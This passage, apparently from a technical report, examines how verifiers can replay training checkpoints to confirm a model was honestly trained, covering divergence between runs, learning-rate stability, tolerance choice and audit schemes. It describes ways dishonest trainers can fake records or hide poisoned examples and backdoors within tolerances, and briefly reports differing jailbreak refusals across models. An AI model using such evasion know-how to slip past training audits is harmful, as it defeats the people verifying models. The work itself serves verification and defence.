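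The trained copies were compared by their l2 distance and by a measure called the loss barrier. The loss was calculated at 11 evenly spaced points along a straight line between the two sets of weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line rises above the level expected from the two ends. If there is no barrier, the copies are considered to lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

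At the start of training, even the 0.01% perturbation produced a large barrier, and so did perturbing just one weight at that scale. Kwok and colleagues say the single-weight perturbation is well below the noise from hardware. But by step 125, or 0.5% of the way through training, the same perturbations produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% produced any barrier.

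This seems to conflict with the 2021 results. Summers and Dinneen kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting the runs vary, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. Two things probably explain this. In the 2021 experiment, new variation kept entering the runs after epoch 50, whereas Kwok and colleagues made only one change. Also, two networks in the same basin can still give different answers on individual images, so their accuracies can differ without a barrier between them.

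Wider, shallower networks were also more stable, as were runs that raised the learning rate more slowly at the start, but combining the two did not eliminate the initial sensitivity. The paper's main text describes larger batches as more stable, but its appendix contradicts this by associating them with higher barriers.

Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, at least for image models. A ResNet-50 fully trained on CIFAR-100 showed practically no barrier when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, even after a 1% perturbation at the start. In language models, longer pre-training sometimes reduced stability. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the final checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. They also found that longer pre-training could make OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights,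 less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems.

A verifier who compares weights can't rely on a low barrier. In the stable ResNet-50 case, the two copies ended up an l2 distance of 39.4 apart after a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times larger, although the barrier was zero both times. Making the change a tenth of the way through fine-tuning, instead of at the start, reduced the distance only to about 38. The evidence that training becomes less sensitive over time is therefore mostly about which basin the model ends up in, and doesn't show that the reproduction error over a long interval is small late in training.

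Kwok and colleagues also recorded the l2 distance throughout training. If the multiplier stayed above 1, the distance would grow exponentially, at a rate called a Lyapunov exponent. They found no such growth over the whole of training, and the curves for different perturbation sizes were almost indistinguishable. One possible explanation is that the distance multiplied rapidly within the first few hundred steps, became too large for the first-order rule to apply, and then grew more slowly.

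The billion-weight language models show a similar pattern. By step 2,500, less than 4% of the way through training, the distance between two full runs with the same seed had reached 85% of the distance between runs with different seeds. Over the remaining 66,869 steps, it rose only to 93.5%. The 2021 full reruns had not shown when this divergence happened. In these language models, a replay one-twentieth as long as the full run would have been almost as uninformative as a full rerun.

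### Far apart in weights, alike in score

At the end of training, the weight vectors of those language models were almost at right angles. But after the first 10,000 steps, each rerun's loss on unseen text stayed within 0.011 of the average loss of three models trained with different seeds. Those three models differed from their average by up to 0.0083.

Part of the explanation is that many sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Take a network with two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and replaces negative results with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two. The first unit has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, and the second has an input weight of 5 and an output weight of 1. Swapping the units changes the weights from (2, 5, 3, 1) to (5, 2, 1, 3), an l2 distance of 5.1, but the network's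 output stays the same for every input. A layer with 64 hidden units has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orderings.

Other changes in the weights have almost no effect on ordinary inputs. Perturbing Belrose and Scherlis's digit classifier along the about 3,000 unchanged directions hardly affected its predictions on test images. It did change predictions on images of random noise, so the perturbed network was not equivalent to the original. A verifier could measure these differences in full by comparing the weights, but would miss them by testing only ordinary inputs.

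Reordered units don't seem to explain why copies of the same network diverge, though. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to rearrange the units of one copy to match the other as closely as it could, and the barriers remained. A better algorithm might find a better match, but the copies' internal responses to the same images also differed. They had probably learned different functions that scored about equally well.

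An overall score can't distinguish between such functions, because it averages over many examples. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, two models with 90% accuracy would each make 1,000 mistakes. The single-bit experiments imply that two such models would disagree on about 1,060 images, even though their accuracies usually differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

Larger language models trained from different random seeds may end up behaving more alike than smaller ones. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to the next token at different stages of training. The models first became more similar, then diverged sharply, and then all but the smallest slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase. The models agreed more on common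 words than on rare ones.

Agreement between runs can also be poor on behaviour that the training loss barely constrains. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares which adversarial harmful requests models refused after further training. Refusals correlated at about 0.98 between models that shared the same pre-trained weights. Between separate pre-training runs with the same seed, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.85, only slightly higher than the average of 0.81 for runs with different seeds.

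The difference can be much larger in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. A rounding difference that changes one word of an answer also changes the data for the next step, so the gap can jump in a way the first-order rule doesn't cover. Feng, Goodman and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve arithmetic puzzles in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). They kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch, which alters the rounding but not the exact mathematics.

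Across six such configurations, the models solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles and admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures. The reward depended on solving the puzzle and not on admitting failure, so training did little to constrain how often they admitted it. Feng and colleagues repeated one configuration without changes, and all five repetitions gave the same result bit for bit.

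## What the learning rate does to the error

The learning rate, which the trainer chooses, partly determines whether the gap between a recorded run and its replay grows or shrinks. It scales the error that each step adds and affects how later steps change the error already there.

### One step of plain gradient descent

Suppose two machines start from the same weights and compute slightly different gradients, $g$ and $g'$, for the same batch. After one step of plain gradient descent, their weights differ by

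$$w' - w = -\eta\,(g' - g)$$

A learning rate ten times higher therefore makes the reproduction error ten times larger. But the update, $-\eta g$, also becomes ten times larger, so the rate cancels out of the ratio between them:

$$\frac{\|\eta\,(g'-g)\|_2}{\|\eta\, g\|_2} = \frac{\|g'-g\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

For example, if the gradient has length 2 and the difference has length 0.00002, a learning rate of 0.1 gives an update of 0.2 and an error of 0.000002. At a rate of 0.01, both are a tenth as large, and their ratio is still 0.00001. A fixed tolerance that suits the highest rate in a run would be ten times too loose once the rate has fallen tenfold, which is a reason to scale the tolerance with the update.

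Errors with other causes may not depend on the learning rate. For example, saving FP32 weights in a 16-bit format adds a rounding error that is the same size at any rate, so it becomes larger relative to the update as the rate falls.

### The highest stable rate

Over many steps, the existing gap matters too. In a direction with curvature $h$, a small gap shrinks only if its multiplier, $1 - \eta h$, lies between −1 and 1:

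$$-1 < 1 - \eta h < 1 \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0 < \eta h < 2$$

If $\eta h$ is below 1, each step moves both runs part of the way to the bottom of the valley, and the gap between them shrinks smoothly. If it is between 1 and 2, both runs overshoot the bottom but land closer to it than they started, so the gap shrinks but changes sign at each step. Above 2, they land further from the bottom than they started, and the gap grows.

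Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a curvature of 20, for which the highest stable rate is 0.1:

| Learning rate | Multiplier | Gap after 12 steps, relative to the start | Gap after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.0000000002 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.07 | 0.0000000002 |
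| 0.10 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 9 | 83,000,000 |

Along a direction of negative curvature, a gap grows at every positive learning rate, because the multiplier is always above 1. A lower rate slows the growth per step. With a curvature of −1, one step at a rate of 0.1 multiplies the gap by 1.1, and ten steps at 0.01 multiply it by about 1.105. Lowering the rate therefore helps a verifier who replays a fixed number of steps, but it hardly helps if the verifier has to replay more steps to cover the same amount of learning.

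In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found persistent negative curvature in all the language-model pre-training runs they examined, with models of up to 787 million weights.

### The edge of stability

The curvature changes during training, so a learning rate chosen to be below the limit at the start may not stay below it. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent, using the full training set at every step, and tracked the largest curvature in any direction. It tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, then stayed at or just above that value. They call this regime the edge of stability.

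In one run at a learning rate of 0.01, the largest curvature rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until the loss jumped about 215 steps later. The loss then recovered and continued to fall, though unevenly. If the curvature had been fixed, the swings would have kept growing.

At the edge of stability, each step multiplies the gap between two runs in the sharpest direction by about −1, so the gap changes sign but hardly changes in size. Whether it grows over many steps depends on how far and how often the curvature exceeds the stability limit. Training therefore no longer reliably shrinks differences in the sharpest directions, though the two runs won't necessarily separate exponentially.

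Staying below the edge can require many more training steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the largest curvature rose from about 6 to 2,228. To stay stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the same network needed 329 steps.

Most training uses small batches, and the curvature differs from batch to batch. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature in some direction is 0 for half the batches and 30 for the others. The average, 15, is below the limit of 20. But half the steps leave the gap unchanged and the other half multiply it by −2, so its size doubles about every two steps. Replaying the same batches doesn't prevent this, because the gap is still multiplied by the same factors.

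*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that small-batch training can be unstable even when the full-data curvature is below $2/\eta$. The relevant quantity is the curvature of a batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. In the experiments of *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with a learning rate of 0.01 and three batch sizes, this curvature clustered near $2/\eta = 200$.

There is some disagreement about how often language models train at the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues simulated training from saved checkpoints. They used a simplified loss with fixed curvature and compensated for the negative curvature. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate used in training but diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints were similarly close to the limit, except when the batches were small enough.

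In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the batch size for a model with 150 million weights. They concluded that most of training happens at the edge whatever the batch size, and that with small and medium batches the instability comes mainly from differences between batches. In their view, Cai and colleagues couldn't detect this by varying only the learning rate. Both groups measured how close training is to the limit, not how fast two nearby runs separate.

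### The 2021 test over twelve steps

In their 2021 experiments, Jia and colleagues tested how the learning rate affects the normalised reproduction error, with 12 steps between checkpoints. Changing the rate had no significant effect while it stayed well below 1, but the error rose sharply at a rate of 1. They suggest that training may be unstable at such a high rate, so that a tiny difference leads to distinct weights after a few steps.

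The stability condition supports this explanation. For a gap to grow a hundredfold in 12 steps, it must be multiplied by about −1.47 at each step, so the learning rate times the curvature must be about 2.5. That requires a curvature of about 2.5 at a rate of 1, but about 25 at a rate of 0.1.

It is less clear why the error changed so little at lower rates. If the error came from differing gradients, cutting the rate tenfold should have cut it about tenfold, at least where the gap wasn't multiplying. Perhaps most of the error came from something that doesn't scale with the rate, such as saving checkpoints in a 16-bit format. The changes may also have been too small to notice next to the jump at a rate of 1.

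Twelve steps are too few to show whether a gap is slowly compounding. A multiplier of 1.02 per step enlarges a gap more than 2,000-fold in an epoch but by only 27% in 12 steps. The test therefore suggests that ordinary learning rates are safe for very short intervals on small image classifiers, but it provides no evidence that the learning rate is unimportant over an epoch.

### How fast nearby runs separate

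Three researchers and their colleagues at a physics institute in Mallorca have measured how the separation of nearby runs depends on the rate. They train a network, then train several copies whose starting weights differ very slightly, and record the l1 distance $d_t$ from the original after each step. If the distance grows exponentially until step $\tau$ and then levels off, the Lyapunov exponent is

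$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\ln\frac{d_\tau}{d_0}$$

An exponent of 0.69 means the distance doubles at every step. All of the experiments use plain gradient descent on the full training set at a constant learning rate, so variation between batches does not affect the results.

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, began with a network of only 83 weights that identifies iris species from four measurements of the flower. They changed each starting weight by at most 0.00000001. The results at three rates were very different:

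- At 0.01, the copies drifted apart slowly and irregularly, without exponential growth.
- At 1, the distance grew exponentially from about 90% of 500 starting points. The average exponent among these was 0.33, or 39% growth per step.
- At 5, training was erratic and the network learned little.

In a preliminary test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Danovski and colleagues also saw the error grow exponentially at a learning rate of 1, although the loss fell smoothly. A verifier therefore can't infer from a smooth loss curve that a replay will stay close to the original.

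In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) followed this up with a network of 50,890 weights and all 60,000 MNIST training images. They used 50 starting points with five copies each, and learning rates from 0.01 to values at which the network no longer learned. None of the starting points led to exponential growth at low rates, but almost all did at high rates. The change happened between rates of 1 and 10.

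The network reached 90% accuracy on test images fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, which is also where the share of unstable starting points reached nearly 100%. At a rate of 10, the average exponent was 0.68, so the distance almost doubled at every step. The growth lasted about 30 steps, long enough to turn a difference in the ninth decimal place into one about as large as the weights.

The same pattern appeared on the iris data and CIFAR-10, with other network designs, and with a penalty on large weights. The largest curvature settled near $2/\eta$ at learning rates $\eta$ of 7.5 and 10, which connects these results to the edge of stability. These rates don't transfer to other networks, because the curvature differs. All the networks were small, and the target accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 30%.

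A loss with a single weight shows how runs can separate exponentially without the weights growing without limit. Jiménez-González and colleagues use $w^4/4 - w^2/2$, which has minima at −1 and 1. The curvature at both is 2, so the highest stable rate is 1. At a rate of 2, the update turns $w$ into $3w - 2w^3$. If we write $w = \sqrt{2}\sin\theta$, then

$$3w - 2w^3 = \sqrt{2}\,\sin 3\theta$$

so each step triples the angle $\theta$, and with it any difference in the angle between two runs. The weight never leaves the range from −1.41 to 1.41, yet two runs whose angles differ by 0.00000001 have nothing in common after about 17 steps. This combination of exponential separation and bounded values is what mathematicians call chaos.

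In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) returned to the MNIST network. They reduced each run's path to one number per step and compared 26 runs at each learning rate, all starting from almost the same weights. The final values stayed within a narrow range at rates below about 7.5 and spread out widely at higher rates. In one pair of runs at a rate of 10, the ups and downs in accuracy stopped matching after about 20 steps.

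Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth with ResNet-20, possibly because a growth phase of about 30 steps would be hard to see in a plot covering 25,000 steps.

### The cost to a verifier

A trainer chooses the learning rate to get a good model quickly, and in the MNIST experiments the best rate for that was one at which almost every run was unstable. If the same is true of larger models, a verifier can't expect the trainer to use a rate that keeps long replays close. The table shows how many steps it takes for a gap of 0.00000001 to reach 0.001 at different growth rates, and how many more steps a verifier gains if the initial gap is a thousand times smaller:

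| Growth per step | Steps to reach 0.001 | Extra steps from a gap 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 581 | 349 |
| 39% (iris, rate 1) | 35 | 21 |
| 97% (MNIST, rate 10) | 17 | 10 |

If the error grows as it did on MNIST, even a great improvement in precision would allow only ten more steps, so the verifier has to replay shorter intervals or eliminate the rounding differences.

### Adam's first step

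With Adam, a tiny gradient difference can cause a large error at the first step, when the update is

$$w_1 - w_0 = -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

As *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) notes, the fraction is roughly the sign of the gradient when $|g|$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. The table shows the error, as a multiple of the learning rate, when rounding turns a zero gradient slightly positive on one machine and equally negative on the other, with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$:

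| Gradient on the two machines | Error with plain gradient descent | Error with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.000001 | 0.000002 | 1.98 |
| ±0.0000001 | 0.0000002 | 1.82 |
| ±0.00000001 | 0.00000002 | 1.00 |
| ±0.000000001 | 0.000000002 | 0.18 |

The error approaches but can't exceed twice the learning rate. When gradients are smaller than about $10^{-8}$, $\epsilon$ starts to reduce the error, although Adam still makes it nearly 100 million times larger than plain gradient descent would.

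The total error depends on how many weights change direction. If most weights move by about $\eta$ and a fraction $f$ of them move the wrong way, the l2 error divided by the length of the update is about $2\sqrt{f}$. One weight in 10,000 gives a ratio of 0.02, and one in 100 gives 0.2. As with plain gradient descent, the error is proportional to the learning rate but the ratio doesn't depend on it.

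Once the running averages have built up, the effect is usually tiny. If a weight's gradients have a root mean square of 0.01, a new difference of 0.0000002 changes its next update by only about 0.000002 times the learning rate. But if a verifier resets the averages, the problem returns at the first replayed step.

Adam also has a different stability limit over many steps. It divides each weight's movement by the typical size of its gradient, so the curvature has to be rescaled in the same way. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the largest rescaled curvature settles at

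$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the curvature limit is $38/\eta$, which is 19 times the limit without the running average of gradients. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports an exception at extremely small learning rates, where the curvature often stays below the limit.

Kwok and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 training runs became more sensitive to small changes in the weights when they replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, so Adam's higher limit doesn't make runs easier to repeat. They suspect that Adam leads training into more sharply curved regions, but they did not test this.

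### Warm-up and decay

The learning rate usually climbs from near zero to a peak during warm-up, then decays. *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization* (2024) attributes instability early in training to Adam's large first updates and describes warm-up as an effective but slow remedy.

Warm-up also limits the error from a wrong sign. With OPEN-1B's 667-step warm-up, a weight that moves the wrong way at the first step is off by at most about 0.0000013, compared with 0.0009 at the peak rate. By the time the rate is high, the averages contain hundreds of gradients. But even a warm-up ten times as long did not remove the early sensitivity in Kwok and colleagues' experiments.

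Learning-rate decay reduces the error that differing gradients add at each step and raises the curvature limit, but training may not stay below that limit. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 0.01 to 0.0067, the largest curvature immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new limit. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that small networks at the edge before a gradual decay had returned to it afterwards. In language models, however, Cai and colleagues found that training was no longer at the edge once the rate had decayed far enough. Language-model training may end before the curvature reaches the new limit.

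The curvature also seems to be steadier late in training. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with an approximation that holds the curvature fixed, starting from different checkpoints, while the learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak. With batches of 64 sequences, starting from a checkpoint in the first 60% of training, the approximation predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the full run. From the checkpoint at 90%, it stayed that accurate for 8.4% of the run. The approximation leaves out negative curvature, so this result doesn't rule out a gap between runs that grows slowly.

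A verifier can therefore probably replay long intervals most easily late in a run, when the learning rate is low. If storage is limited, it makes sense for the trainer to save checkpoints more often early on and around the peak learning rate than near the end.

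## Choosing how much difference to accept

A verifier who can't expect identical bits has to choose a tolerance, the largest reproduction error to accept. It has to be larger than the errors that rounding alone causes in honest replays, or honest trainers will fail (a false rejection). It also has to be smaller than the errors of false records, or those records will pass (a false acceptance).

Whether any tolerance can separate honest records from false ones depends on what the verifier wants to catch. Suppose replays of honest records differ from the recorded weights by 0.1% to 8% of the distance the weights moved. If the trainer never computed an interval and recorded unchanged weights, the difference is 100%, so any tolerance between 8% and 100% works. But if the trainer swapped one training example, the difference might be only 1%, and no tolerance could then accept every honest record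 and reject that one.

### The 2021 rule

Jia and colleagues give a simple rule for the tolerance:

$$\text{largest honest error} \;<\; \text{tolerance} \;<\; \text{reference distance}$$

For ResNet-20 with a checkpoint after every step, this leaves a very wide range, from the largest l2 error of about 0.07 to the reference distance of 71.4. The upper limit is far too high for checking short intervals. A verifier with a tolerance of 1 would follow the rule and still accept a record that left out an update of length 0.5.

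Jia and colleagues say the verifier should calibrate the tolerance before checking begins, because the right value depends on the hardware, the model's design, the data, the checkpoint interval and the training settings. They add that the law could prescribe an acceptable range. Their rule of thumb is to use the average size of a few gradient updates. This is rather loose when there is a checkpoint after every step. Omitting a step causes an error as large as the missing update, so the omission would pass if that update was smaller than the average.

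The tolerance also has to be loose enough for an honest run to pass every check. In the 2021 scheme, the verifier replays the largest updates in each epoch and rejects the run if any replay fails. Even one check per epoch means 200 checks for ResNet-20. If each check of an honest run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the tolerance, an honest trainer would still fail 18% of the time.

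Published tests have since got false records accepted under the 2021 scheme, at less cost than honest training, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

### Why one number suits only a few steps

The honest error changes during a run, so a tolerance that suits one stage may not suit another. Here is what happens to a fixed tolerance of 0.002 under plain gradient descent if the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak and the gradients stay the same size:

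| | At the peak rate | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one update | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Honest error | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Tolerance as a share of the update | 4% | 40% |

The verifier would reject a record that was wrong by 10% of the update at the peak, but accept one that was wrong by 30% at the end.

The right tolerance also depends on the hardware and the checkpoint interval. In LeNet experiments by Suliman and colleagues, replaying on another GPU made the ordinary error about ten times larger, so a tolerance calibrated on one machine could reject honest work from another. Differences have more time to grow over longer intervals, so Su and colleagues calibrate their gradient limits separately for each interval length.

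### Tolerances relative to the update

Dividing the error by the size of the update removes much of this variation. Choi and colleagues did this in their 2023 work on proof-of-training-data, the problem of showing which data produced a model. Their verifier chooses the largest acceptable ratio and how often an interval of honest training may exceed it.

Replaying every interval would take as much compute as training, so the verifier first checks all the intervals with a test that needs less. A language model usually has a lower loss on text it has just trained on than on comparable text it hasn't seen. The verifier samples 1% of the examples from each interval and checks whether the loss on them fell when the trainer supposedly used them. The test takes four loss calculations per sampled example, including those for comparison examples, and each needs about a third as much compute as a gradient.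 In total, it uses 0.01 × 4/3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for training. The verifier then replays the suspicious intervals and a few random ones.

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published SciCheck, a scheme with a calibrated ratio for scientists who check one another's models. The trainer publishes a full specification before training. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and, after each epoch, publishes a hash that fixes that epoch's checkpoints. The verifier picks ten intervals at random, replays them, and divides each error by the distance the replay moved.

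To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model to the same specification and replays intervals of that run. If $r_{\text{own}}$ is the largest ratio among them, then

$$\text{tolerance} = \max\left(10\, r_{\text{own}},\; 0.0001\right)$$

The factor of ten is a safety margin. The minimum of 0.0001 matters when the verifier's own replays match exactly, because ten times zero would allow no rounding differences on the trainer's machine.

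Nguyen and colleagues tested the checks, but not the public record, on three small networks with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One separated signal from background in particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. They made 405 honest runs and 1,215 false ones. In the false runs, the trainer flipped the signs of some gradient entries, corrupted some training examples, or stopped early and made up the rest of the record. Each kind of cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples or steps.

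SciCheck rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted examples. It rejected none of the honest runs on the particle and digit networks, but 6 of 135 (4.4%) on the cat-and-dog network. The only false runs it accepted were those with a made-up ending:

| Share of the run made up | Accepted, particles | Accepted, cats and dogs | Accepted, digits | Chance that ten draws all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
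| 10% | 38% | 47% | 31% | 35% |
| 30% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most of these false acceptances happened because, by chance, the verifier didn't draw a made-up interval. On the cat-and-dog network, 22 of the 45 runs with 10% made up passed the replays. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws included a made-up interval. In the other, the verifier drew the partly computed interval in which training stopped, but its ratio of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

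That tolerance was so high because some image operations didn't repeat exactly on the GPU. Across the cat-and-dog experiments, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so the largest error in the verifier's own replays ranged from 0.5% to 8.4% of the movement. With a tolerance of 0.84, a record would pass if its weights moved in the right direction but only a fifth as far as they should. It could also pass with an update pointing up to 57 degrees away from the correct one.

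A single reference run is a weak basis for a tolerance. On the medium-sized cat-and-dog network, replays led to three false rejections, but to none when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the trainers' runs with the same seeds and gave the verifier new reference runs. The tolerance may also be too small if the verifier calibrates on a different machine from the trainer's, because $r_{\text{own}}$ then leaves out the difference between the machines. Going by the LeNet results, that difference could use up the whole tenfold margin.

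Before the replays, SciCheck runs a test that needs less compute, using statistics that the trainer reports for each step. The most useful statistic is the squared mean of the gradient entries divided by their mean square. Flipping the signs of a random share $s$ of the entries leaves the mean square unchanged but shrinks the mean to $1-2s$ of its original value, so the statistic falls to $(1-2s)^2$ of its original value. This is 64% for a share of 10%, 16% for 30% and zero for 50%. The test rejects a run whose average for this statistic is below 40% of the verifier's, so it rejected all the runs with 30% or 50% of signs flipped but few of those with 10%.

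The statistics barely helped detect runs with made-up endings, for which the trainer reported slightly altered statistics from genuine training. Given one such run and one honest run, the detectors rated the made-up one more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so a replay is needed to show that someone did the computation.

Replaying the ten intervals took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But a complete verification used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. The scheme therefore saves compute only if the verifier can use one reference run to check several submissions.

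### How many intervals to check

If a share $f$ of the intervals is false and the verifier draws $n$ at random, the chance of drawing at least one false interval is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| Share of intervals that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

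The number of randomly chosen steps to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one false step is roughly 3 divided by the share of steps that are false. This number doesn't depend on the length of the run, so even a long run needs few checks if the trainer has skipped a large part of it.

The formula assumes a long run. In a short one, the verifier needs somewhat fewer checks because it never has to draw the same interval twice. If 10 of 1,000 intervals are false, 258 checks, rather than 299, give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if only one of the 1,000 is false, the verifier has to check 950 of them for the same chance, which is nearly a complete rerun.

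These odds also assume that every false interval fails when the verifier replays it. If half of them fall within the tolerance, the verifier can detect only the other half. With 1% of intervals false, it then needs 598 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

False rejections follow the same formula. If an honestly computed interval fails once in 1,000 times, a verifier who makes 300 independent checks will reject an honest run 26% of the time. Finding rare cheating takes many checks, so each check needs an extremely low rate of false rejection. Raising the tolerance lowers that rate but lets more false intervals through. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a failed interval several times to see whether the recorded weights are clearly an outlier. This helps if the error varies between replays, but not if it comes from a consistent difference between the trainer's hardware and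 the verifier's.

The trainer must not be able to predict which intervals will be checked. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the ten intervals are announced epoch by epoch, the trainer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest drawing each interval independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer cannot use the draws in one epoch to predict those in the next.

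A financial penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. In an example from Su and colleagues with 1,000 steps per interval, the trainer would have to deposit about \$2,436 if the verifier checked 1% of the intervals, but only \$493 if it checked 5%. The calculation requires estimating how much the trainer would gain by cheating, which is hard for something like a hidden backdoor.

### An audit of a 7-billion-weight model

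Xia and colleagues, also in November 2026, combined random draws with a search for unusual steps. Their system, REPLAYAUDIT, allows no numerical difference between the replay and the trainer's record, so it requires matching hardware and software and deterministic training.

The main test used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, for 100 steps. The trainer saved a complete checkpoint every five steps. For each step, it also recorded hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after the step, along with the reported loss, learning rate and length of the update. Each record contained a hash of the one before it, so changing an old record would break the chain. The trainer sealed the whole chain before the verifier drew any steps.

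The verifier scored each step by how unusual its reported numbers were, mainly the change in loss since the previous step and the length of the update. For each quantity, the score is

$$z_i = \frac{|v_i - \text{median}(v)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|v_j - \text{median}(v)|}$$

where $v_i$ is the value at step $i$. The denominator is a measure of typical spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The verifier added the scores together, drew eight steps at random from the 15 highest-scoring, then drew two more from the remaining 92.

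Xia and colleagues planted three false entries: a wrong loss at step 19, a wrong update length at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier sampled steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74, and started replaying them in order, each from an earlier checkpoint. The first seven passed. At step 35, the trainer had reported an update of length zero, but the replay gave 0.085, so the verifier rejected the run and stopped.

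The verifier had replayed 34 steps when it stopped, some more than once. The audit took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that training took, even though it stopped early. The steps drawn for checking did not include step 19, which had a false loss, and the verifier stopped before reaching step 51. Separate checks of those two steps rejected both, and a check of an honest step passed.

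Concentrating checks on unusual steps helped detect some kinds of cheating but not others. In a 200-step run with five false steps, checking ten steps chosen uniformly at random has a 23% chance of including at least one false step. When the false steps used four times the stated learning rate, three of the five ranked among the most unusual 15% of steps in each of three runs, and concentrating checks there raised the chance to 64%. When the false steps were skipped updates, they rarely looked unusual, and the chance was 30% in one run but only 5% in the other two.

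A false step is more likely to be detected than drawn, because each replay also runs the steps between the checkpoint and its target. With uniform draws and five-step intervals, ten replays had a 55% chance of covering at least one of the five skipped updates.

Xia and colleagues then timed complete audits of an honest run on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They knew where the false steps were in other runs, and used this to choose enough draws for at least a 90% chance of selecting one. Compared with uniform sampling, looking for unusual steps reduced the typical audit time by 49% for five steps with a raised learning rate and by 67% for ten, but increased it by 38% for five skipped updates. A real verifier wouldn't know which case applied. The trainer also supplies the numbers used to rank the steps, so a verifier needs enough uniform draws to have a reasonable chance of selecting a false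 step even if the ranking is useless.

### Poisoned examples inside the tolerance

The main objection to tolerances is that a small change can do serious harm. Srivastava and colleagues worry that trainers could add poisoned data or a backdoor, and argue that comparing weights is not a robust defence when hardware differences alone make the weights diverge. Xia and colleagues object that a dishonest trainer can shift the weights slightly while staying within the tolerance, and that these shifts can accumulate from one interval to the next.

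A rough calculation shows how easily a verifier's tolerance could hide the replacement of one example. Suppose the trainer replaces one example in a batch of 128 for a single step of plain gradient descent. The gradient of one example is usually longer than the batch average, because the gradients of different examples partly cancel. If the original and replacement gradients are each five times as long as the average and at right angles to each other, the error is $5\sqrt{2}/128$, or about 5.5% of the update. A verifier who replayed that step alone with a tolerance of 5% would catch the replacement.

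If the verifier replays 50 steps at once, and the steps have equal length and unrelated directions, the weights move about seven times as far as in one step. The error falls to 0.8% of the movement, assuming later steps neither enlarge nor shrink it. The combined error from six such replacements would stay under 5% even if they all pushed in the same direction.

Shorter checkpoint intervals help, but they may not be enough if the verifier relies on a single norm. Su and colleagues' attack on ResNet-152 under an l2 tolerance changed 60 of the 100 chosen answers even with a checkpoint after every step. Their gradient limits blocked the attack, but they calibrated those limits on particular models and GPUs and did not prove that every harmful change would exceed them.

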